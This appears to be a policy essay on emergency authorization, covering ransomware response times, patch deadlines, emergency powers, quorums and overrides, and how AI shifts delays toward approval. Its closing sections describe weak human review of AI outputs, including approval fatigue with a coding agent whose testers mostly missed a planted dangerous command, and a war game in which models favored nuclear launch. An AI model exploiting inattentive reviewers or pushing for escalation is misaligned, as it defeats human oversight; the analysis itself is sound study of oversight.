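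### The speed of intruders

Government reports give some idea of how long defenders have to approve a response. In February 2025, the FBI and CISA reported that the criminals behind Ghost, a type of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), had in several cases locked files within a day of breaking in. In November 2025, they and partner agencies reported that another ransomware group, Akira, had sometimes stolen data just over two hours after getting in. These were fast attacks, and the agencies did not publish averages.

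The best-known average for how fast attackers move comes from CrowdStrike, which sells security software. It found that criminals took 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike's customers are not a random sample, and alarming figures help its sales. Moving to a second machine also usually comes well before the worst damage.

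If each approver takes 30 minutes on average to respond, as assumed earlier, the incident lead has an 8 percent chance of getting all three further approvals within half an hour if he asks in sequence, and a 25 percent chance if he asks everyone at once. If he only has to ask the system owner, the chance is 63 percent. Within two hours, these chances rise to 76, 95 and 98 percent. A chain of approvals would therefore usually be quick enough to stop an Akira-style theft if the defenders noticed the break-in immediately, but too slow to keep the intruder on one machine.

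Defenders seldom notice an intrusion immediately. CISA reported in September 2025 that intruders had entered a federal agency's network on July 11, 2024, and stayed for three weeks before the agency's security staff found them. One of the agency's security tools had raised an alert on July 15, but nobody acted on it. Approval slowed the response later, because the agency's change control board had to agree before CISA could install more detection software. CISA did not report how long the board took. Some Chinese state hackers have stayed in American infrastructure networks for at least five years, so an hour spent getting approval by telephone makes little difference against them.

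### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel the US East Coast uses. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee in its control room found a ransom note on a computer screen and told the operations supervisor, who ordered a halt. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the Senate that employees began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. Staff could stop the line on safety grounds without asking an executive, so the authorization delay was close to zero. They presumably spent most of the hour before the shutdown understanding the problem.

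The shutdown lasted five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, and the average national price of gasoline passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. The economists Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria estimated that the shutdown raised prices in the affected areas by an average of only about 4 cents a gallon. Blount also decided to pay a ransom of $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million.

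The attackers had entered the company's office network through an old remote-access account, and investigators found no evidence that they had reached the computers that run the pipeline. The shutdown may have been unnecessary, but nobody could know that at 5:55, and a pipeline under a criminal's control could do far more harm than a closed one. Another approver would have faced the same uncertainty and might only have delayed the decision by an hour.

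An organization that lets a supervisor shut down all operations needs to have practiced restarting them. At Colonial, preparing for the restart could have reduced the harm more than requiring another signature for the shutdown. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining the company nearly $1 million, mostly for inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart, which the regulator said had made the fuel shortages worse.

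### Shorter deadlines for fixing flaws

Organizations can prevent many intrusions by installing patches, the software updates that fix known flaws, but attackers also read the announcements of those flaws. In the 2024 intrusion that CISA described, attackers used a flaw in mapping software 11 days after it was disclosed. On July 24 they used the same flaw to enter a second server, when the agency they had attacked was still within the time CISA had allowed for fixing it.

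A serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, became public on December 3, 2025. Within hours, Amazon saw hackers linked to China trying to exploit it. AI makes it cheaper to develop attacks this quickly. Saad Ullah and colleagues reported in 2025 that their AI system had produced working exploits for 428 of 841 published flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each, and models have improved a great deal since then.

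CISA's 2021 directive gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix most newly listed flaws that attackers are already exploiting, though CISA can set another date and often allows three weeks. In July 2025, it allowed one day for a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment. For the React flaw, it first allowed three weeks, then moved the deadline up to December 12. CISA can also order agencies to disconnect equipment, and in early 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect a remote-access product from Ivanti. Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives for the government's most sensitive systems.

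In 2026, progress in AI led to a debate over whether CISA's ordinary deadlines should be much shorter. Supporters of shorter deadlines argue that three weeks is a long time when an exploit may take hours to write. Opponents argue that agencies need time to test patches and often have too few people to install them. A deadline does not by itself shorten an agency's internal approvals, which can be a large part of the wait. Nesara Dissanayake and colleagues studied 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organizations over four years and found that the leading cause of delay was coordination between the people and teams involved.

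Patches can also do damage. In a 2017 study of open-source software, Frank Li and Vern Paxson found that about 5 percent of security fixes harmed the program they were applied to. Waiting lets other users discover the faults first. In 2002, Steve Beattie and colleagues weighed that benefit against the growing risk of attack and found that the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release. Attackers have become much faster since, so the best time today is probably earlier, at least for systems reachable from the internet.

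Suppose that waiting to install a patch lowers the chance that it causes an outage by 4 percentage points, and that an intrusion costs ten times as much as the outage. Waiting 14 days is then worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion is below about 0.03 percent a day, and waiting three days only if it is below about 0.13 percent. A public web server with a flaw that criminals are already exploiting could easily exceed both limits, while a machine with no internet connection might stay below them. A single deadline for both would be too slow for the server or needlessly risky for the isolated machine.

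On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had missed the fault, and the company had sent the update to all those computers at once. It now releases such updates in stages so that it can catch a fault on a few machines before the update reaches the rest.

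Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. But organizations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. This official explanation covers only the NSA's outage and does not establish that anyone skipped an approval. An approver who only read the change request might well have missed the fault. A trial on a few machines would have been more likely to reveal it and could have taken hours instead of weeks.

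## Does an emergency call for a single decision-maker?

The case for putting one person in charge of an emergency has four premises:

1. Emergencies reward speed more than accuracy.
2. Extra approvers delay action.
3. The delay does more harm than the errors that the extra approvers would have prevented.
4. No arrangement keeps joint authorization without the delay.

If all four are true, authority should rest with one person.

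Extra approvers can delay action, as they did at the Capitol on January 6, though the delay sometimes lasts only minutes and sometimes doesn't slow the overall response. The other three premises are more doubtful. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "one person" could mean the top leader or the nearest competent official. In Valencia and Kerr County, one person had the authority to decide on a phone alert, and the alerts were still late. The Coast Guard crews who rescued people after Katrina were fast because each crew could act on its own. Their success supports giving many people the authority to act, but it doesn't support a rule that makes everyone wait for a president.

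### Hamilton, Posner and Vermeule

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single decision-maker in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), writing that "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more easily to one man than to a group. He also thought a single executive was easier to hold responsible, since the members of a council can blame one another. But he wanted this arrangement only for the executive, as he thought quick decisions in a legislature more often do harm than good.

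The fullest modern version of this argument is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule wrote during the disputes over detention, interrogation and surveillance that followed September 11. The book opens by saying that in a national emergency "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher (2007), in *Online Symposium*, accepted this description as largely accurate but doubted the book's thesis that Congress and the courts are right to behave this way.

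Posner and Vermeule start from the premise that security and liberty are both valuable, and that beyond some point a government can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. When a threat grows, the best balance moves toward security, and somebody has to decide how far. The executive can get this wrong, but it has the intelligence reports, can keep secrets and can change course within hours. Judges lack these advantages, and they are even less suited to the decision in an emergency because their rules and experience come from ordinary times. Posner and Vermeule conclude that courts should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it.

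The book answers two common objections. The first is that frightened officials overreact. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make people attend to a real danger, and that judges and legislators feel it too. The second is that emergency powers tend to become permanent. They reply that American governments have usually given up these powers once a war was over, and that nobody has shown why the powers would persist.

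The comparison between the executive and the courts matters for any joint authorization, because an approver who knows less than the person asking may catch few mistakes and block some good actions. That is a reason to choose approvers with relevant knowledge, such as the hospital's system owner in a cyberattack, but it doesn't show that one person should decide alone. Joint authorization also differs from the court review that Posner and Vermeule were writing about. Courts usually review a detention or surveillance program after it has begun, so they seldom delay its start. Deference to the executive also leaves the approvals within it in place. Once Louisiana had asked for troops, every later office in the request chain belonged to the executive branch.

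### Why hospitals keep their checks

Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) disputes the assumption that urgency is a reason to drop rules. Holmes describes two nurses who rushed in to give his daughter a transfusion while she lay in a coma after a fall. One read the blood type aloud from the bag while the other read it from the patient's file, and then they swapped the bag and the file and repeated the check. They knew that minutes mattered, but they took the time to check because people under pressure make fatal mistakes that are easy to avoid.

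Holmes, a law professor, concludes from this that rehearsed rules protect a team against the effects of stress. People under stress freeze, panic or fix on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit mistakes. Rehearsed rules also save time, because nobody has to work out who does what. They still leave room for improvisation, since a nurse who checks blood by habit has more attention left for whatever is unusual about the patient. Holmes cites Michigan's intensive care units, where bloodstream infections fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

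The nurses' check is a small case of joint authorization. It adds little delay because the second nurse is already in the room and the reading takes seconds. Fully matching donated blood to a patient can take most of an hour, so when someone is bleeding to death, doctors give type O blood without waiting for the match. Similarly, staff in the Michigan program could stop a colleague who skipped a step only when the patient was not in immediate danger. Emergency medicine therefore supports Holmes on brief, rehearsed checks but his opponents on long ones.

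Double-checking is also popular despite limited evidence that it works. In 2020, Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking medicines and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. A second nurse who expects the first to be right may overlook a mistake.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that people can deliberate beforehand and put the results into procedures, which then let them act very quickly. She told David Johnson of the *Boston Review* that governments often use a false claim of urgency to set deliberation aside. *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) summarizes her examples. Bystanders who have learned CPR don't look around for an expert when a stranger's heart stops. Communities in Saskatchewan sign mutual-aid contracts that specify who will bring which tool, so that people don't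 all bring shovels and no rope. In effect, these are standing delegations that the people concerned have agreed on together.

In an earlier essay on September 11, Scarry criticized what she called "the argument from speed", the claim that modern weapons leave no time for shared decisions. She contrasted the centralized military, which failed to protect the Pentagon, with the passengers of United 93, who stopped their hijackers. She calculated that the military had at least 55 minutes to begin responding to American 77, the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission later found that the military learned only at 9:34, three minutes before the crash, that the plane was missing, because the FAA had not passed on what it knew. Missing information explains that failure better than central command does. The passengers are better evidence that shared decisions can be fast. At least one said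 by phone that they had voted on whether to attack, and they attacked 29 minutes after the hijacking began. But they were all in one cabin and needed no one else's permission.

### Crises without a rehearsed rule

An obvious objection to Holmes and Scarry is that nobody can rehearse for something that has never happened. After September 11, defenders of executive discretion argued that terrorism on this scale fit neither criminal law nor the law of war, so the old rules were no guide. In *Democracy Won't Help*, a reply to Scarry's essay, Paul Kahn also doubted that eighteenth-century models would solve twenty-first-century problems, though he was no more confident that expensive weapons would.

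Holmes answers that it is a mistake to assume a new threat must be urgent. A cardiac arrest is urgent but familiar, so a team can follow specific instructions. The threat of nuclear terrorism was new, but it would last for decades, so there was plenty of time to consult. For threats like that he recommends rules about how to decide, similar to the rule of getting a second opinion before major surgery. A government can decide in advance who must review each detention, even though it may not yet know whom it will need to detain. He adds that speed and secrecy are more useful for carrying out a policy than for choosing one.

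That leaves crises that are both new and urgent. At about 9:45 on September 11, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. It was his first day in the job, and nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 planes landed safely over about three hours. Waiting for approval from the FAA's leaders, the airlines and the White House could have left another hijacked plane in the air. Sliney's order is good evidence for letting one official act in such a crisis. But it was also unusually safe to give alone, because a mistake would have stranded passengers and cost the airlines money, and he could have reversed it the same day. An order to shoot the planes down would have been just as new and urgent, but a mistake would have been far worse.

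### The cost of deciding and the cost of error

Anyone who claims that delay does more harm than error is comparing the size of two harms. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offer a way to make this comparison in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing the rule a group will use to make later decisions, without knowing which side of each decision she will be on.

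A group's decisions can hurt a member who never agreed to them, and Buchanan and Tullock call this harm external costs. If any resident could order street repairs at public expense, for example, each would order too many and everyone's taxes would rise. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because each member can then block whatever would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. They rise steeply near unanimity, because each person's consent is then needed and anyone can hold out for a better deal. The best rule requires agreement from the number of people that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

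The number of people who should have to agree depends on the kind of decision. Buchanan and Tullock would require something close to unanimity for taking people's property and much less for ordinary public services. They also expect a rule that lets anyone act to cost more than a rule that names one person to act. For example, a single road commissioner would order fewer needless repairs than a town where anyone could order them.

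The theory needs some adjustment for emergencies. External costs come mainly from conflicts of interest, while a second officer who checks a flood warning is looking for mistakes. But the same trade-off applies, and a simple break-even rule follows from it. Suppose that an action has a 5 percent chance of being an error that costs 50 units of harm, and that a second approver would cut the chance to 1 percent. The approval prevents 0.04 × 50 = 2 units of harm on average. If delay costs 2 units an hour, it is worth waiting up to one hour. In general:

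longest worthwhile wait = (reduction in the chance of error × cost of the error) / cost of delay per hour

If the emergency makes delay ten times as harmful, the longest worthwhile wait falls to six minutes. If it also makes an error ten times as harmful, the limit returns to one hour. Emergencies often increase both harms, so urgency alone doesn't determine whether to wait. A further approver who cut the chance of error from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would prevent only a quarter of a unit of harm. At the original rate of harm from delay, that justifies waiting at most seven and a half minutes, so the next check can easily fail to justify its delay even when the first one is worthwhile.

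In many emergencies, the harm comes from missing a deadline instead of building up steadily each hour. Suppose delay does no harm for an hour, but then the chance to act is gone and 40 units are lost. One named approver with the 30-minute average response time used earlier has a 13.5 percent chance of missing the deadline, for an expected loss of 5.4 units, which is more than the 2 units the check saves. If any one of three equally good approvers can give the second approval, and they respond independently, the chance that none responds within the hour is 0.25 percent. The expected loss falls to 0.1 units, so the check becomes worthwhile in the same emergency.

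The harm from delay is hard to compare with the harm from error, because for most emergencies nobody knows how many bad actions a second approver would stop. The experiment in Punjab comes closest to measuring this trade-off, and there the check on small purchases cost more than it saved. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 are a case for requiring checks, since an error could have killed millions. Delay probably does more harm than error in rescues, patches for exposed servers and flood alerts, where a mistake does little harm or can be reversed. That is probably not true of weapons, and it can't be true of emergencies in general.

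In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock add that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if reaching a decision took almost no time or effort. Few governments will ever make decisions that easily. Even so, their argument implies that when approvals become quicker, there is reason to require more of them. The case for a single decision-maker therefore depends heavily on how fast joint authorization can be.

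### Emergency powers and deaths after disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, report that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in disasters. If concentrated authority saved lives, we would expect fewer deaths in those countries.

Their analysis covers natural disasters in up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations. They scored each constitution on six points. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who else must consent and what grounds are enough. The other three concern what the executive gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend civil rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected, the country's income and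 population, its form of government, its region and the previous year's deaths.

The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link with deaths. The ease of declaring an emergency, which depends partly on whether others must consent, had no clear overall effect. This is the analysis's closest measure of joint authorization, and it provides no evidence that requiring consent increases deaths.

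The results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of the number of lives involved. For sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods, Bjørnskov and Voigt's model relates the logarithm of deaths to the logarithm of people affected. Their figure of 15 percent for countries where declaring an emergency is particularly easy therefore probably means that when 10 percent more people are affected, about 1.5 percent more die. They write that 15 percent of the affected people die, which is far too high as a literal share. Even in Haiti's 2010 earthquake, about 220,000 of 3.7 million affected people died by the official count, or 6 percent.

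It is uncertain even whether emergency powers raise or lower deaths. Constitutions rarely change, so the study mostly compares different countries, and those that give presidents sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals, worse buildings or more corrupt officials than the controls capture. This worry is more serious because the link with deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, although the extra powers exist only after a declaration. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims, and they find more repression after severe disasters where the executive gains more power. But powers that nobody has activated can't have slowed a rescue. The study also scores the text of constitutions, while many governments handle floods under ordinary laws. Its results are a reason to doubt that emergency powers save lives,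 but only weak evidence that they cause deaths.

### Standing delegation in the United States and Japan

Several arrangements keep joint authorization without the delay, so the claim that none exists is the easiest of the four to test. One is the US military's immediate-response authority, a standing delegation. Commanders may send the people and equipment under their command to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage if a local official asks for help, conditions are serious and there is no time to ask higher headquarters. They must report this up the chain of command at once and reassess within 72 hours whether the need remains. They may not refuse help because the town can't promise to pay, and they may not use soldiers to police civilians.

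After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, commanders at two nearby bases used this authority to send medical helicopters, ambulances and dog teams while the Pentagon was still organizing the federal response. The authority is less useful in a catastrophe like Hurricane Katrina, both because the local officials who would have asked for help were cut off and because a commander can send only what he already has.

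The authority is also easy to stretch. In March 2009, after a gunman killed ten people in southern Alabama, Fort Rucker sent 22 military police to the town of Samson, where they helped at checkpoints. The Army's inspector general later concluded that this had broken the law against using soldiers as police. Everyone involved seems to have meant well, as is usually the case when a standing delegation grows beyond its limits. An official can also redescribe an action until it fits the approved class. The main protections are a narrow definition of that class and prompt notice to someone who can stop the action. NSPM-13, which delegates authority over cyber operations, is harder to judge on either point because its text is secret.

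Before the Kobe earthquake, Japan had already delegated authority to send troops in an emergency, but hardly used it. The earthquake struck at 5:46 a.m. on January 17, 1995, and killed more than 6,400 people. Under Japanese law, the governor of a prefecture normally had to request troops, stating what had happened and where he wanted them. The law also allowed the military to go without a request if there was no time to wait, but did not specify which situations qualified. A separate rule let commanders help in disasters close to their bases, and before 8 a.m. a regiment at Itami had sent soldiers to a collapsed railway station nearby. The prefecture made its general request at about 10:00, more than four hours after the earthquake.

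Only part of those four hours was authorization delay. The prefecture's communications had failed, and its staff did not know how bad the damage was. The regional army headquarters was on an emergency footing by about 6:30, so waiting for the request delayed it by at most three and a half hours. Blocked roads also slowed the troops. Few of the dead could have been saved in that time. Medical examiners who studied about 2,400 of the victims in Kobe estimated that more than 90 percent had died within 15 minutes. Neighbors pulled out most of the survivors. In her interview with Johnson, Scarry credits Japan's 300,000 neighborhood associations, whose members had never drilled for an earthquake but were used to looking after their streets together.

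Later in 1995, Japan specified when commanders may deploy without waiting for a governor's request. They may do so to gather information, to save lives when there is no time for a request, or when a governor is clearly unable to make one. A mayor who can't reach the governor can notify the defense authorities directly. The military now keeps units on call around the clock and sends aircraft to look for damage after any strong earthquake.

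When the earthquake of March 11, 2011, struck at 2:46 p.m., the governor of Iwate requested troops at 2:52, and the navy ordered its available ships to sea in the same minute. The request had taken four hours in Kobe in 1995, but the new rules were not the only reason for the improvement. Japan's governors had seen what happened to Hyogo's governor, and communications were better. The old law had already allowed troops to go without a request, so the new rules mostly changed clarity and practice. Commanders in 1995 had reason to hesitate, because many Japanese remembered the 1930s and distrusted an army that acted on its own initiative.

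### A quorum with alternates

A quorum rule lets a group decide without waiting for absent members. The US Federal Reserve had to use one at short notice in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash. Lending to such a firm normally required the votes of five members of the Fed's board, but two of the seven seats were vacant and a third governor was traveling, which left four. After September 11, Congress had allowed the available members to approve an emergency loan if the others couldn't be reached in time, provided that there were at least two and they all agreed. The four approved the loan on the morning of Friday, March 14. Bear Stearns received $12.9 billion through another bank, which repaid the Fed on Monday.

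In 2010 Congress required the Fed to get the Treasury Secretary's consent for its emergency lending programs. The Fed still announced three of them on March 17 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic disrupted financial markets. The Secretary had strong reasons to agree, and he and the Fed's chairman were in constant contact. The episode shows that joint authorization can work within days or hours in a financial crisis, but it is no guide to what happens when the two officials disagree.

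ICANN, the organization that runs the internet's address system, uses a more formal quorum. It has two secure sites with seven outside keyholders each, and at least three of a site's seven must help staff sign the data that lets computers verify addresses. In February 2020 a broken lock on a safe delayed the signing for several days, although enough keyholders were available. Two months later the pandemic kept keyholders from traveling, so some sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough data for nine months instead of the usual three. The internet kept working, but for that signing the staff held both their own credentials and the keyholders' keys, which the quorum was supposed to prevent.

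A dishonest requester can abuse a quorum by asking only the approvers likely to agree, or by asking again after a refusal. Whoever appoints the alternates can choose obedient ones. A rule that shrinks the quorum when members are missing also gives people a reason not to look hard for them. Sending each request to every approver, recording refusals where all of them can see, and naming the alternates before the emergency would make these abuses harder. A quorum that requires too few approvals can also pass more bad requests than one official would, according to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis of committees.

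### Emergency override with later review

An override removes the wait, so access to it needs limits. At Google, the override for the company's internal network works only from a few locations with extra physical security. The company also tries to reduce the need for overrides. Under what it calls Zero Touch, staff have no direct access to live systems and make predictable, controlled changes through tools with multi-person approval built in. Engineers can then make most urgent repairs without an override. Google's account describes practice at a very large company and doesn't measure how many overrides were justified.

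Many hospitals let doctors open the records of patients they are not treating if they give a reason, which the system logs. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined the logs of Norwegian hospitals in 2006 and found that staff had used this exception for more than half of the patients whose records they opened. Most of them probably had a good reason, since the ordinary permissions fit the work badly. But there were too many overrides for anyone to examine each one, which makes it hard to detect a nurse who reads a neighbor's file.

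Overrides also fail when the reviewer works for the person under review, or when the harm is permanent. After a review, an organization can discipline an engineer and restore a deleted file. But Britain couldn't use a review to get its money back from PPE Medpro once the company was insolvent, and no review could undo a missile launch. Overrides therefore work best for reversible actions that are rare enough for someone outside the team to investigate every one.

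### Authority that lapses unless others confirm it

A country can also let the executive act alone, but only for a short time. Under French law the cabinet can declare a state of emergency for up to 12 days, and only an act of parliament can extend it. The government declared one on the night of the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, so the police had their new powers within hours. Within a week the National Assembly voted by 551 to 6 to extend it for three months. Requiring parliament's approval did not delay the police, because parliament debated while the powers were already in force.

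Parliamentary approval was also a weak check. Parliament repeatedly extended the emergency, until November 2017, then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. In the first weeks, the police used house arrest, meant for terrorism suspects, on about two dozen climate activists before a conference in Paris. Legislators who refuse to confirm an emergency that has already begun must take protection away from a frightened public, which is much harder than declining to grant new powers.

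For a time limit on emergency powers to work, the powers must end unless someone other than their holder votes to continue them. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, so the official who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the President can veto that, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, counts 54 active emergencies, some of them decades old, up from 30 in 2013. That increase is hard to reconcile with Posner and Vermeule's confidence that emergency powers recede.

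Even a well-designed requirement for confirmation helps only if governments obey it. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful declarations were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve. This may be partly because a constitution with more requirements gives a government more to break. But the link also fits what officials did under Noem's $100,000 limit, when several DHS contracts came in at $99,999. People who expect approval to be slow look for a way around it, and an emergency gives them a better excuse to do so.

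## Which delays remain when AI carries out government action

AI can draft a request for helicopters, compare it with the rules and send it to every office in a request chain within minutes. It can't get an official off an airplane or make a governor agree with a president. How much time it saves in an emergency therefore depends on where the time was going. Past emergencies contain examples of each part of a delay:

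| Part of the delay | Example | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what happened | 11 hours to confirm a levee breach in New Orleans | Much shorter where cameras, sensors or messages exist |
| Drafting and forwarding the request | FEMA's requests that came back for rewording | Much shorter |
| Checking law and policy | The discussion in Valencia about telling people to stay indoors | Shorter for familiar questions |
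| Reaching the officials | The Fed's traveling governor in 2008 | Little change |
| Understanding the request | The shoot-down order that officers did not pass to their pilots | Shorter or longer |
| Disagreeing | The White House and Governor Blanco over a joint commander | Little change, possibly longer |
| Carrying out the action | The 20-hour drive from Nevada to Texas | Near zero for software, little change for trucks |

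### What AI shortens and what it leaves

AI already helps officials find out what is happening. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analyzing video, which lets 20 people do work that once required 2,000. This saves staff, but it doesn't mean that a commander learns about a target a hundred times sooner. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI also helped American forces identify potential targets rapidly in the 2026 war with Iran, but gives no times. Such systems also need data to analyze. In Altadena, wind had grounded every aircraft, and after Katrina, no plan called for using the military's reconnaissance planes to look for flooding.

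AI also speeds up drafting, though the time saved can be lost at later steps. In a British government trial published in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence that such savings made the department more productive. Both trials used models from 2024, so AI probably saves much more drafting time now. But a finished draft still has to wait for the next person to review it. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials at the US Transportation Department expected staff to get a draft regulation from Google's Gemini in about 20 minutes. They aimed to have a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, nearly all of it for other work.

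AI can also quickly check a request against a clear rule, but somebody has to answer for the result. In October 2025 two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help write court orders that contained serious errors. Both orders had gone out before the usual review. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but some legal questions have no settled answer, and an official who might later face a judge will want advice signed by a lawyer.

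Reaching the officials takes about as long as it did without AI. Software can call an official and all her deputies at once, which saves the minutes staff would spend dialing. After that, the wait depends on who is awake and near a secure telephone.

AI can shorten or lengthen the time officials need to understand a request. A good summary of a 200-page file saves hours, but a bad one is dangerous. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to look for Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the tool, which saw only the beginning of each contract, had valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A current model with the whole contract would do better, but an official who doubts a summary still has to read the file. AI can also produce plans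 too complicated to follow in the time available. The stakes are highest for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon says a human will remain part of every decision on their use, but Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says in a Washington Post report that this doesn't settle how much AI will influence the human's decision. In a recent war game at King's College London, many leading models quickly favored launching.

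Delays caused by disagreement are the hardest for AI to remove. Governor Blanco and the White House both understood the proposal for a joint commander, but they wanted different things. AI might have suggested a compromise sooner, but it could also have quickly drafted long objections for each side's lawyers.

Carrying out an action takes almost no time if the action is a computer command, such as disabling an account or stopping a payment. In the invented case of the flooded town, waiting until 11:00 for approvals didn't delay the work, because the crews weren't ready until 11:30. An AI agent is ready at once, so every minute of waiting for approval postpones the action. Authorization can therefore add more delay than it used to, even if officials answer just as quickly, because fewer other delays overlap with it.

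### From 12 hours to 2.1

Suppose an agency takes 12 hours to act in an emergency. Its staff spend 11 hours preparing, then wait one hour for two officials to approve the action. If AI cuts preparation time by 90 percent, to 1.1 hours, the total falls to 2.1 hours. Approval still takes one hour, but its share of the total rises from 8 percent to 48 percent.

Approval may now be the main obstacle. Removing the two officials would once have saved a twelfth of the time and would now save almost half. Further progress in AI can't help much either. Even if preparation took no time, the agency would still need an hour for approval, so the process could never become more than 12 times as fast as it was. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that as the rest of a job gets faster, the part that nobody can speed up soon takes most of the time.

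The other reading is that the agency has kept its safeguard and become nearly six times as fast. The public waits 9.9 hours less than before, and the two officials are no slower. On this view, their share of the total time rose from 8 percent to 48 percent because the other steps got faster, and the higher share is no more a reason to remove them than the lower one was.

Both readings use the same arithmetic, and the decision window determines which is more useful. If the agency has three hours to act, the old process misses the deadline by nine hours and the new one meets it even with the officials' approval, so dropping that step wouldn't change the outcome. If it has 90 minutes, the new process meets the deadline only without the approval step. If it has 50 minutes, the agency misses the deadline with or without approval. With AI, approval decides the outcome when the window is between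 1.1 and 2.1 hours, compared with 11 to 12 hours without it. Whether the officials now matter more depends on how many emergencies fall in each range, and nobody has counted them.

The window for action can also shrink, because an enemy or a criminal with AI may well attack faster. When both sides speed up, the comparison with last year's 12 hours offers little reassurance. Floods, however, won't rise any faster because of AI. The case for treating approval as the obstacle is therefore much stronger in war and computer security than in disaster relief.

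The agency can often save time without removing anyone. Suppose reaching the officials takes 40 minutes of their hour, and reading and deciding takes the other 20. If the agency starts calling them when the AI starts work, the 40 minutes overlap with the 66 minutes of preparation. The total is then 86 minutes instead of 126, just within the 90-minute window, and the same two people still read the same finished request.

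### More requests than officials can read

Faster preparation will probably increase the number of requests officials receive, although the 12-hour example assumes that number stays the same. An office that needed 11 hours to prepare a request hesitated before making one. If it needs only about one hour, it may ask for more things and split them into smaller requests, and every other office may do the same.

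Suppose that two officials must both approve each request, that each spends five minutes on it, and that they work eight hours a day. They can handle 96 requests a day. If AI raises the number of daily requests from 60 to 600, they fall behind by 504 a day, and the wait grows until somebody changes the arrangement. To keep up, they would have to spend only 48 seconds on each request, or read 96 properly and sign the other 504 unread. Either way, most of the protection would be gone, even though the records would show two signatures on every action and almost no delay.

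In war, human review of targets chosen by AI may already take only seconds. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined each target independently. In 20 seconds, a second person would learn little beyond what was already on the screen.

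The obvious remedy is to send the officials fewer, larger decisions. They might approve one plan to freeze a criminal group's accounts, with a limit on the amount and an expiry date, instead of 600 separate freezes. The approval then covers a class of actions, so defining that class well becomes more important than signing quickly.

### How well people check an AI agent's requests

The best recent data on this concern Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on a user's computer. It ordinarily asked permission for each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company has since replaced most of these requests with an AI check and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

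Users approved 97 percent of the requests, but a careful user might do the same, because most commands are harmless. To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

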